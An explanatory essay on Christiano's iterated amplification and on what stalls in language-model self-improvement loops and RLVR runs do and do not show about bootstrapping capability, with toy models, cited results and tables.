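# What plateaus in self-improvement loops imply for iterated amplification

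## Iterated amplification and the argument from plateaus

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for building a strong AI system out of a weak one by repeating two steps. The amplification step is any procedure that gets better answers from a model than it gives directly, such as sampling many attempts, searching, or splitting a problem among several copies of the model. The distillation step trains a new model to produce these better answers in one pass. Each round of amplification and distillation starts from the model that the previous round produced. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the proposal from 2016 onwards, mainly for tasks that are too hard for a human to do or to judge.

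Researchers have since run similar training loops on large language models. Performance tends to improve for a few rounds and then hit a plateau, a stretch of rounds in which measured performance stops rising beyond noise. Some people take this as evidence against bootstrapping, the idea that a model can gain ability over rounds without a stronger teacher. Others suspect the plateaus come from repeated problems, weak amplification steps, or unreliable grading in these particular loops.

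### One round, step by step

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) illustrates the amplification step with a human who has twenty seconds to answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, with help from a question-answering system A. Asked directly, A replies that it does not know. The human then asks how to quantify solubility, and A answers that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The human asks for the amounts that dissolve in a litre, and A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The human concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. A could already produce both numbers but lacked a plan for getting and comparing them, which the human supplied.

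Distillation turns the result into a training example that pairs the original question with the final answer and leaves out the steps between. A new model trained on many such pairs can compare solubilities in one step, and in the next round the human can use such a comparison as a small part of answering a larger question.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) developed this into a training procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the human's place. In their notation, X is the model, H is the human, and Amplify^H(X) is the human working with several copies of X. At first X answers at random, so the amplified system is just H, and X learns to copy the answers H can give alone. H can then use X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. As this repeats, X is always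 learning from a system modestly better than itself. To reduce H's work, the researchers also train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines subanswers, which takes far fewer examples to learn than the whole task. The finished model need not split problems up, because the splitting serves only to generate training data.

The human also supplies the standard for a good answer, since the procedure has no external reward. In the paper's example of a transit plan, that standard is implicit in how H weighs subanswers about cost, reliability and the people served. The hope is that X learns this standard along with the skill. The term "iterated amplification" is now also used more broadly for any pairing of an amplification step with distillation, with or without a human.

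Accounts differ on where the loop starts. Cotra's guest post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, assumes a first model with nearly human-level abilities, though a reader's comment there, citing an exchange with Christiano, calls that assumption misleading. Language models start somewhere between that level and a random start, because they have already learned a great deal from human text. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sketches the version that most people now have in mind. A model such as GPT-4o reasons at length through a vast number of calls before it answers, a successor is trained to give the final answer without the reasoning, and the process repeats. The essay cites as a precedent AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which reached superhuman play through such a loop, but warns that the language-model version "may plateau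 quickly".

### What the loop could reach at best

Suppose that distillation lost nothing and the rounds went on forever. The first amplified system is a human alone. The second is a human who can consult systems as good as the first, and the third is a human who can consult systems as good as the second. Christiano calls the limiting case HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this infinite tree, but it is useful because it describes what one form of iterated amplification would be approximating. *Capability amplification* argues that, under some simple mathematical assumptions, repeated amplification converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH.

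The theory behind the proposal therefore predicts a plateau. A loop that levels off is behaving as expected, and this is a problem only if it levels off at a low level of capability. How capable HCH itself would be is an open question. Christiano raised a hard case in the same essay. Suppose that each human in the tree works for one day and has never met calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would jointly write a correct explanation of a theory that none of them understood. He thought this sounded like a hard problem and offered no solution.

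Christiano's original capability claim was about which policies (rules for turning inputs into outputs) amplification can reach. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies connects them and amplifying each policy in the chain gives something at least as good as the next. He aimed to make as many policies as possible, ideally all of them, reachable from the trivial policy that does nothing. An obstruction is a dividing line that the amplification procedure cannot cross, because amplifying any policy below the line gives a result that is still not as good as any policy above it. Obstructions depend on the procedure, so one that stops a human with twenty seconds may not stop a human with a day. Christiano recommended searching for obstructions and, at the same time, for procedures that get around them.

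By 2018 the claim had become more optimistic. Christiano and colleagues call it their key assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy, and they stress that the collaboration need only help "at all". If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the amplified system still provides a useful training signal. This assumption is enough for a single round but too weak for many. If nothing is lost in distillation, gains of 10% in every round multiply ability more than tenfold in 25 rounds. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each round, they approach a total of about 21%, however long the loop runs. Bootstrapping far therefore requires that the help does not fade as the model improves. The paper supports its assumption by analogy with human organisations, which outperform individuals, but the analogy does not establish that the help would persist.

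The proposal's second claim, about alignment, is that if the human's intentions guide the first system and neither step corrupts them, the strong system at the end will still act on them. The two claims are easy to confuse. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, blamed part of the confusion on the comparison with Go, because people judge a Go program by a single measure and often don't distinguish its capability from its alignment. Plateaus in test scores are evidence only about capability, since a loop could keep improving a system's abilities while its aims drift, or preserve its aims without improving its abilities.

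### What the loops are made of

A verifier is whatever judges an answer right or wrong. In the logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. A short program can check a proposed solution exactly by testing each statement against its speaker's type. Another model trained to mark solutions can also check it, but less reliably. The model solving the puzzle can also be its own verifier, either by judging its solutions or by sampling twenty and taking the most common one.

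That last arrangement is a closed loop, in which every solution, label and judgement comes from the model in training. If the checking program replaces the vote, the loop is no longer closed, even though the model still writes all the solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that this difference can matter. A model with 4 billion parameters could improve itself on puzzles with two or three inhabitants, but it struggled to produce training signals good enough for it to learn puzzles with six to eight unless it had the correct answers to learn from. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback. Christiano's scheme as first described is not a closed loop, because the human's choices enter every amplification step.

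How much a model can learn from judging its own answers depends on its generation–verification gap, which is the improvement from using those judgements to filter or reweight the answers. If a model solves 40% of problems directly and 48% when it picks the attempt it judges best out of ten, the gap is 8 percentage points. A model that judges answers no better than it produces them has a gap of zero, so it learns nothing from filtering its own work.

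The task distribution is the set of problems that the loop trains on, and how often each appears. Christiano and colleagues point out that it must cover the subquestions as well as the questions of interest. For example, if the loop is meant to teach the helper to judge which of two substances is more soluble, it must also train the helper on how many grams of each dissolve in a litre. Otherwise the helper will give bad answers to the subquestions that the human relies on it to answer.

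In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers have a model attempt problems whose answers can be scored automatically, then train it to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, if the model writes twenty programs for a programming exercise and three pass the tests, training makes it more likely to write programs like those three. Sampling and checking act as the amplification step, and the training update acts as distillation. RLVR therefore has the same basic structure as iterated amplification, except that an outside verifier replaces the human in Christiano's version.

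Researchers measure what such training has added using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves 40 out of 100 problems with one try each and 70 with 64 tries each, its pass@1 is 0.40 and its pass@64 is 0.70. Large values of k detect rare successes. If a model gets a problem right in only 5% of attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 independent tries. A model's reach is the set of problems it can solve with a very large number of samples. Concentration is training that makes answers already within reach more frequent. Compounding means gains that speed up from round to round or carry the model beyond its starting reach. Bootstrapping a strong system from a weak one requires compounding.

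### A toy model of a plateau

A one-line recurrence shows why a flattening curve is hard to interpret. Let a be the model's accuracy and c a ceiling. The amplification step closes a share h of the distance between them, and distillation keeps a share d of that gain. After one round, accuracy moves from a to

a + d·h·(c − a).

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. All three rows of the table start with a = 0.40, c = 0.70, h = 0.5 and d = 0.8. In the first row, nothing else changes. In the second, the ceiling rises by 0.05 after each round. In the third, the ceiling stays fixed, but the amplification step weakens as h halves each round.

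| Case | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.592 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.677 |
| Rising ceiling | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.687 | 0.752 | 0.811 |
| Weakening amplification | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.580 |

The first loop levels off at 0.70. The second passes 0.70 in the fourth round, which is compounding if 0.70 was the model's starting reach, even though its gains shrink from 0.12 in the first round towards 0.05. The third stalls at about 0.58, with roughly two-fifths of the original distance to its ceiling remaining. After two rounds, the first two loops differ by 0.02. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.6 is about 0.022, so an experimenter who stopped there could not tell them apart.

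Running more rounds would separate the curves but would not show what sets c. It could be the hardest problem in the training set, the starting model's capabilities, or a verifier that accepts a constant share of wrong answers. It could also be a limit that would remain even if every part of the loop were replaced. The test can impose a limit as well. Because the top score is 1.00, the second loop's measured ceiling must stop rising after six rounds, even if the model keeps learning.

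Real loops follow curves of this shape. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modelled a loop in which a language model samples several answers, scores them itself and trains on the best. They assumed that the difference in quality between the model's direct answers and the answers it selects drives improvement in both. Direct answers improve faster, so the difference shrinks and both qualities approach a limit exponentially, as in the first row of the table, where the distance to the ceiling is 0.30 × 0.6ⁿ after n rounds. The curves fitted training runs on several models and datasets.

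In Sun and colleagues' formula for the limit, the total improvement is α/(α − β) times the starting difference, less a constant, where α is the rate at which direct answers improve and β is the rate for selected answers. When selection barely improves, the loop uses up its initial advantage and stops. When selection improves almost as fast as solving, the limit is much higher. Sun and colleagues also argue, with supporting experiments, that judgements from an outside verifier raise the limit, and that it matters little when in training they are introduced. These results deserve some caution because quality was measured by the model's confidence in its answers, not by whether the answers were right. Still, they provide a worked example in which the same exponential flattening can occur at quite different levels, depending on the verifier.

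### The argument in premises

The inference from stalled loops to a verdict on iterated amplification can be set out as follows.

1. Current self-improvement loops plateau after a few rounds.
2. These loops are fair tests of iterated amplification.
3. The plateau would remain even with better tasks, amplification steps and verifiers.
4. So iterated amplification cannot bootstrap far.

Premise 1 has the most direct support. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the empirical consensus is clear that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Some of the evidence for this comes from models that revise their own text within a single session, without any new model being trained. These results are relevant because they show an amplification step that stops producing gains, but they don't cover a full round of iterated amplification, which also requires distillation.

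Whether the second premise holds depends on which loops one counts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work which found that naive repeated training on self-generated text improved only toy language models, and that the gains others had reported depended on prompts and filters designed by humans. A critic can read this as showing that the model contributes little of its own. A supporter can reply that Christiano's human was there to provide such structure, so a loop without it does not test his proposal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as showing that pure closed loops degrade, but adds that no practical system needs to run one and that nobody has established how little outside grounding would be enough.

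Premise 3 generalises to loops that nobody has run yet. Plateaus alone cannot establish it because, as the toy model shows, the same curve can come from a part that could be replaced or from a limit that no replacement would remove. In Christiano's terms, a plateau shows at most an obstruction for one amplification procedure, but the critic needs an obstruction for all of them. Supporting that claim requires either experiments that swap one part and hold the rest fixed, or a theoretical argument that covers every choice of parts.

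The word "far" in the conclusion is also ambiguous. The strong reading is that no loop of this kind will ever take a model much beyond its starting capabilities, even if the tasks, the amplification step or the verifier change. The weaker reading is only that loops built from current components stall early. This weaker conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, and it does not refute Christiano's capability claim.

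## Where self-improvement loops have stalled

Many published self-improvement runs last only three to five rounds, which makes it hard to tell a plateau from a temporary pause. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six loops of 15 rounds each with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on competition problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy in all six loops peaked between the fourth and ninth rounds and then fell.

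| Loop | What the model trains on | Peak round | Accuracy at peak | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Its own answers, checked against the true ones | 4 | 42.99% | 28.93% |
| STaR | Its own solutions, filtered by final answer | 9 | 45.43% | 36.37% |
| SPIN | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 7 | 47.55% | 37.41% |
| AZR | Problems it sets itself | 9 | 48.27% | 41.58% |
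| R-Zero | Problems it sets itself, marked by majority vote | 9 | 48.74% | 44.32% |
| R-Diverse | As R-Zero, with measures against repetitive problems | 8 | 49.91% | 45.47% |

In R-Zero, one copy of the model writes problems and another solves them. The solver attempts each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The problem-writer's reward is highest when about half of the attempts agree with that answer, which favours problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

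The paper labels its runs inconsistently. Its opening analysis presents the loop that peaked at round 4 as R-Zero, but its later tables call that loop "Vanilla", a bare loop built by Wang and colleagues, and list a separate R-Zero run that peaked at round 9. The text also says the Vanilla loop began to decline at round 9, although its accuracy had already dropped to 38.28% by round 8. In the paper's main comparison, the untrained model scores 67.96% on MATH, far above any score in the 15-round runs. The paper doesn't explain this difference, so the rise and fall of accuracy in these runs is more informative than the absolute scores.

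The Vanilla loop's 14-point fall is much too large to be noise on a test of 500 problems. R-Zero's 4.4-point fall could more easily be noise, since it is only about twice the standard error of a single score, and picking the best of 15 noisy scores slightly exaggerates the peak. Wang and colleagues also found the same rise and fall with Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked at round 5, and on programming problems, where Qwen3-4B peaked at round 6.

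The Vanilla model lost abilities it had at the peak. Its pass@8 fell from 75.4% at round 4 to 55.6% at round 15, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. This loop checked answers against the true ones, so wrong answers marked as right cannot explain the decline.

### Measuring what each round adds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the loops were running out of new material, and devised a measure of it called learnable information gain. They take Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and train it briefly on one round's questions and answers. They then use it to score both that round's text and the next round's. The score is the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so text that the small model predicts well gets a low score. The gain for round t is

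C_t = (average score of round t) − (average score of round t − 1),

with both scores coming from the small model trained on round t − 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the old text scores 1.10 and the new text 1.25. The gain is 0.15, because the new round contains patterns that the old one lacked. If both score 1.10, the gain is zero.

In the Vanilla run, the gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping each run once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds would have given an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% at round 15 and 47.15% at each run's best checkpoint. Matching the length and formatting of the text between rounds did not change when the gain fell below this threshold.

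The gain is a good warning of a stall, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. If the small model fitted the previous round's data exactly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds (how far the new data depart from the old) plus the change in entropy (how varied the data are). New content raises the first term and shrinking variety lowers the second, so the two can cancel. The Vanilla model's solutions did become less varied after the peak, so a gain near zero in those rounds doesn't prove that they contained nothing new. The gain also doesn't distinguish useful novelty from useless novelty.

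Wang and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. They built an improved loop that stops when the gain stays low, then gave it new questions from public mathematics collections. The model still wrote and checked the solutions itself. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.55% to 55.67%, which suggests that the loop had stopped partly because it lacked useful problems.

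### Shorter runs in mathematics and medicine

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, tried to make models learn from problems they could not solve. They collected training problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts, then showed it each problem with the correct answer and asked for reasoning that connected the two. They kept the reasoning if the model could use it to reach the right answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving it the kept reasoning as a hint and removing one step at a time until it faced the problem without a hint. The improved model then wrote new reasoning for the next round.

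| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the method saturates after one or two rounds. However, these scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks of very different sizes, and a few answers on the smallest ones can move the average a lot. About three quarters of the 1.5B model's gain in round 2 came from four extra correct answers, three on a contest set of 40 problems and one on a set of 30. Its fall in round 3 came almost entirely from one benchmark, while its scores on four of the other five held steady or rose. Llama's fall is harder to dismiss because its score on GSM8K, a test of about 1,300 school mathematics problems, dropped from 80.5% to 73.3%.

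All three models had already gone through RLVR, which had raised the 1.5B model from 54.2 to 63.6. Measuring improvement from that starting point leaves out most of the gains from repeated sampling, checking and training.

Liu and colleagues inspected the problems that stayed unsolved and found that more than 30, roughly a tenth of the total, had wrong answers in the dataset. In other cases the model rejected the correct answer or gave reasoning that didn't lead to it. They suggest that the loop stops when a model can't explain an answer even after seeing it, because it didn't learn the necessary knowledge in pretraining. The examples fit this explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it by supplying the missing knowledge and running the loop again.

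In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran self-improvement loops on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so this was not a closed loop. In the STaR loop, the model then attempted each remaining question once, and the solutions with the right answer became training data. The ReST-EM loop did the same with ten attempts per question, keeping every correct one.

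STaR started at 38.10% accuracy and scored 35.98%, 37.78% and 38.49% over three rounds. ReST-EM reached 41.63%, 42.81% and 45.48%. When Zhong and colleagues extended both loops to five rounds, accuracy rose and then fell. But by round 3, STaR was only 0.4 points above its starting accuracy, which is well within the noise on 1,273 test questions. Its curve is therefore poor evidence that gains from bootstrapping eventually stop.

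Each round of these two loops retrained the original model on the seed solutions and the newly collected ones, so any damage could pass between rounds only through the training data. Zhong and colleagues think the model may have overfitted to easy questions, which supply most of the correct solutions. The check is also weak on questions with four options, because random guessing passes it one time in four.

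Their method recovers failed attempts that had reached the correct answer before moving away from it, and discards repetitive solutions. It scored 45.33%, 46.50% and 46.58% in the first three rounds and kept improving by shrinking amounts through the fifth. A version that also trained the model to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones reached 50.90% by round 3. STaR used the same starting model and questions, so its 38.49% was not the most this model could get from them.

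### Levelling off, declining, or stopping too soon

People call all of these curves plateaus, but they need different explanations. A curve that levels off suggests a ceiling. If the curve rises and then declines, as in the 15-round runs, further training is doing harm, and stopping early would preserve the best model. A third possibility is that performance was still growing slowly and would have kept rising if the experimenters had continued.

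Slow growth is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Suppose accuracy rises by 4 points with every doubling of training, and each round uses the same amount of training. The second round adds 4 points, and rounds five through eight together also add 4. But the eighth round alone adds only about 0.8 points, which a test of 500 problems would not detect.

A plateau on one test can also hide a decline on another. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with IRPO, a loop that teaches a model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. The model's GSM8K scores were nearly flat over three rounds, at 91.43%, 91.95% and 91.87%. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on MedQA, which the loop did not train on, fell from 52.63% to 41.32%.

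Researchers can estimate a ceiling by fitting a curve to the scores, instead of inferring it from one disappointing round. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for RLVR. Their formula for performance R after an amount of computation C is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting performance, A is the asymptote (the ceiling that the curve approaches), C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. If B = 1, a run achieves half of its eventual gain at C_mid, three quarters at three times C_mid, and nine tenths at nine times C_mid.

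Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. They fitted a curve to its performance over the first 50,000 hours of GPU time, and the curve closely predicted its performance over the next 50,000. The run went through 7,400 training steps without the early collapse that Wang and colleagues saw, although its gains were shrinking.

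They also found that the asymptote depends on the training setup. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. Computing the final layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who saw only the lower curve might have blamed the model for a limit that came largely from numerical error. The choice of loss function also moved the asymptote considerably, while the order of the training problems mainly affected how fast the model approached it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in the same experiments matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation.

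A successful prediction does not prove that the ceiling is real. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with one in which performance rises with the logarithm of computation and never levels off. Both fitted the observed data almost perfectly and accurately predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the computation used for fitting. Khatri and colleagues' predictions with their 8-billion-parameter model extended equally far. The paper argues that performance usually levels off only at much more computation than most reinforcement-learning runs can use.

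Shorter loops provide even less data. Once the starting score is known, the formula has three unknowns, and EvoCoT ran for three rounds, so fitting the formula would leave no data to test it.

### How closely the loops resemble the proposal

| Loop | Source of tasks | Amplification step | Verifier | Rounds run | Main departure from Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | MATH | Several attempts at each problem | True answers | 15 | Selects among complete answers |
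| R-Zero | The model itself | Majority vote over several attempts | The same vote | 15 | A vote replaces the human's judgement |
| EvoCoT | Problems the model had failed | Reasoning with the answer in view, then shrinking hints | True answers | 3 | Steps serve as hints, and nobody delegates them as subquestions |
| STaR on MedQA | Exam questions | One attempt, kept if correct | True answers | 5 | Amplification is only a filter |
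| ReST-EM on MedQA | Exam questions | Ten attempts, keeping the correct ones | True answers | 5 | Attempts do not build on each other |
| RLVR in Khatri and colleagues | Fixed set of mathematics problems | 16 attempts at each problem | Automatic check | 7,400 training steps | Learns from complete attempts only |
| Iterated amplification | Questions of interest and their subquestions | A human consulting several copies | The human's judgement | No fixed number | – |

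None of the tested loops has a human in the amplification step or has copies of the model answer different parts of a question. All the models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, except the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments.

RLVR is the most important comparison because developers have scaled it furthest. It shares the basic cycle of iterated amplification, but its amplification step works differently. In Khatri and colleagues' setup, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and each attempt's training signal depends on its reward minus the average for all 16. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards the successful attempts with a weight of 0.75 and away from the others with a weight of 0.25.

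If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Christiano's amplification step can still work in this case, as it did in his solubility example. Splitting up a question can produce an answer that repeated attempts at the whole question would almost never produce, if the model can handle the parts.

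The distillation steps also differ. Christiano's leaves out the intermediate work, whereas RLVR reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The trained model still writes out its reasoning, up to about 12,000 tokens in Khatri and colleagues' standard setting. RLVR can make successful reasoning more reliable without making it shorter.

The last difference is that RLVR needs tasks with answers that a program can check, whereas Christiano wanted to reach tasks that no human could judge unaided. An exact checker makes RLVR a favourable test in one respect, since the loop doesn't depend on fallible judgement. But RLVR cannot show whether a human working with copies of a model could supply a good training signal for tasks without a checker.

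### How far the first two premises hold

Premise 1, that current loops plateau after a few rounds, fits many small loops, but "plateau" is often the wrong word. The 15-round runs mostly show decline, and the EvoCoT runs are too short and noisy to establish a ceiling. The premise does not extend to large RLVR runs unless a "round" means much more than one cycle of sampling and updating. Khatri and colleagues' model kept improving over thousands of such cycles, though the fitted curve predicts that it would eventually level off.

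Premise 2, that these loops are fair tests of iterated amplification, holds only for the broad sense of the term. The loops test whether a model can keep improving by sampling its own answers, selecting among them and training on the result. They don't test Christiano's original scheme, which has a human in every amplification step, partly because the field defines self-improvement in a way that excludes such schemes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* defines it as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, though the definition allows teachers and outside verifiers.

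The lack of a human in these loops may matter less for capability than the lack of decomposition, since Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program in their own experiments. Decomposition is more central because it is how the amplified system is supposed to answer questions that a single copy cannot. These plateaus are evidence against the original scheme only if there is a further reason to expect that decomposition would stall in the same way.

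## Fixed sets of training tasks

A loop can stall because the model trains on the same few thousand problems in every round, masters the ones it can learn, and keeps failing the rest. If this explains the plateaus, new problems should restart progress. When Wang and colleagues gave a stalled loop new mathematics questions, progress resumed modestly.

### Problems that no longer give a signal

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like Khatri and colleagues' method, it learns nothing from a problem unless the attempts include both successes and failures. For a problem with success rate p and eight independent attempts, the chance of such a contrast is

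1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate p | Chance of a contrast, 8 attempts | Chance of a contrast, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

Problems that the model almost always or almost never solves give almost no training signal. Suppose a training set has 400 problems that the model solves half the time and 600 that it solves 1% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, about 443 of the 1,000 problems produce both a success and a failure in the first round. Once the model solves the easier 400 at a rate of 95%, only about 181 do, and at 99% only about 77 do. Unless practice on the easier problems also helps with the harder ones, improvement becomes very slow while most of the problems are still unsolved. Using 64 attempts per problem would produce both outcomes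 on many of the harder problems, but would take eight times as much compute.

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in a run on MATH with eight attempts per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% gave no contrast, and in those steps only a penalty for drifting from a reference model shaped the update. The share of steps without contrast rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures combine all-correct and all-wrong groups, so we can't tell from them how much of the rise came from mastered problems.

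*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at many points in training and reports a correlation of −0.86 between relative performance and the share of problems with no correct attempt. But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so this correlation can't show that the lack of training signal from those problems caused the poor performance.

The signal disappears partly because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. Eight failures then push the model away from the answers it gave, which slightly raises its chance of success next time. This is better than no signal, but it helps little on problems far beyond the model's ability, because steering away from eight wrong proofs leaves countless others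 to try.

### Ordering problems from easy to hard

If hopeless problems give no signal, a loop could begin with easier ones and move to harder ones as the model improves. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind EvoCoT) works out when this should help. In its model of one round, the loop draws n questions, the language model answers each one, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and a new model learns to imitate the rest.

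With unlimited data, the new model would reproduce only answers that pass the check, so a single round would make it perfect. Real loops do nothing of the kind, which is why the theory concentrates on the number of accepted answers. If the current model has accuracy x, about n·x answers pass. Leaving out a small correction for sampling luck, the theory guarantees with high probability that the next model's accuracy is at least

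1 − γ − K/√(n·x).

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and K is a constant that grows with the number of models training could produce. A better model gets more answers accepted, so its successor has more training data and a better guarantee.

The same formula explains why the gains shrink. Each extra accepted answer raises the guarantee by less than the last, and the loop can accept at most n answers per round. For example, with γ = 0.05 and K/√n = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% accuracy has guarantees of 58%, 69% and 71% after one, two and three rounds, and the guarantee then stays near 71%. Quadrupling the number of questions raises this limit to about 84%. A model that starts at 4% has no useful guarantee, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from.

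These are lower bounds on accuracy, so a plateau in them doesn't prove that accuracy must plateau, although Liu and colleagues describe self-improvement as "inherently bounded" on this basis. Their experiments give more direct evidence that a stall depends on how well the tasks suit the model. Over three rounds on GSM8K, Qwen3-32B improved from 38.6% to 43.8%, while Llama-3.2-1B fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. On the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a set of problems sorted by topic and difficulty, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 18.9% to 36.1%, while Qwen3-32B slipped from 97.9% to 96.7%.

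The amount of data mattered too. With 2,400 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7%, but with 600 it fell to 23.5%. Allowing up to 16 attempts at each of the 2,400 questions raised the final score to 32.9%.

Liu and colleagues compared two loops with the same number of rounds and questions. One trains on a fixed mixture of all difficulty levels, and the other follows a curriculum, spending one round on each level from easiest to hardest. The curriculum has a provably better guarantee when there are enough questions per round, the starting model is good enough, and each level is moderately harder than the one before. The order hardly matters if the levels are nearly the same, and if the jumps are too large, the model gets too few answers accepted at the next level. In an experiment on finding shortest paths in graphs, the curriculum typically began to beat the mixture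 somewhere between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round.

On DeepMind Mathematics, combining a curriculum with a fixed mixture often worked best. A curriculum that put 80% of its weight on the scheduled level and spread the rest evenly beat the fixed mixture by 17.1 points on chains of addition and subtraction, compared with 10.6 points for a strict curriculum. On finding the nearest integer root, the strict curriculum did 6.6 points worse than the fixed mixture. Liu and colleagues left out topics where the schedule made little difference, so these gaps are larger than those on a typical topic.

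A curriculum of this kind makes better use of the available problems but doesn't add new ones. Once the model has mastered the hardest level, the loop still runs out of useful tasks.

### Problems that keep getting longer

A program can generate an endless supply of harder arithmetic problems by making the numbers longer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this to test how far a model could improve by training on its own answers. They first trained a language model with 14 million parameters on two million correctly answered additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, then trained on those answers along with the earlier data. Although nobody corrected its answers, the model reached near-perfect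 accuracy at 100 digits.

The loop works because a model that has mastered n-digit addition can usually also add numbers with n + 1 digits. Training on those answers then lets it add numbers with n + 2 digits. The loop has almost no amplification step, since the model answers each problem directly. Supplying slightly harder problems each round is enough to turn a small amount of generalisation into a large one.

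Harder tasks required filtering the training answers. For addition with the numbers written in the usual order, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds without filtering. Most wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. The loop then ran for 60 rounds, and accuracy stayed above 98% for additions of up to 70 digits. For multiplication, they trained five models and kept answers on which at least four agreed. This raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31% to 93.3% on products of five-digit and six-digit numbers. With both filters, the models progressed from five-digit to nine-digit multiplication in 31 rounds.

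These loops compound in the full sense. After more rounds of addition or string copying, the model could handle problems further beyond its training data, so it could safely take larger steps. In multiplication, a schedule with larger steps reached ten digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. Lee and colleagues chose those steps by checking the model's accuracy against the true answers, which a loop without a verifier couldn't do.

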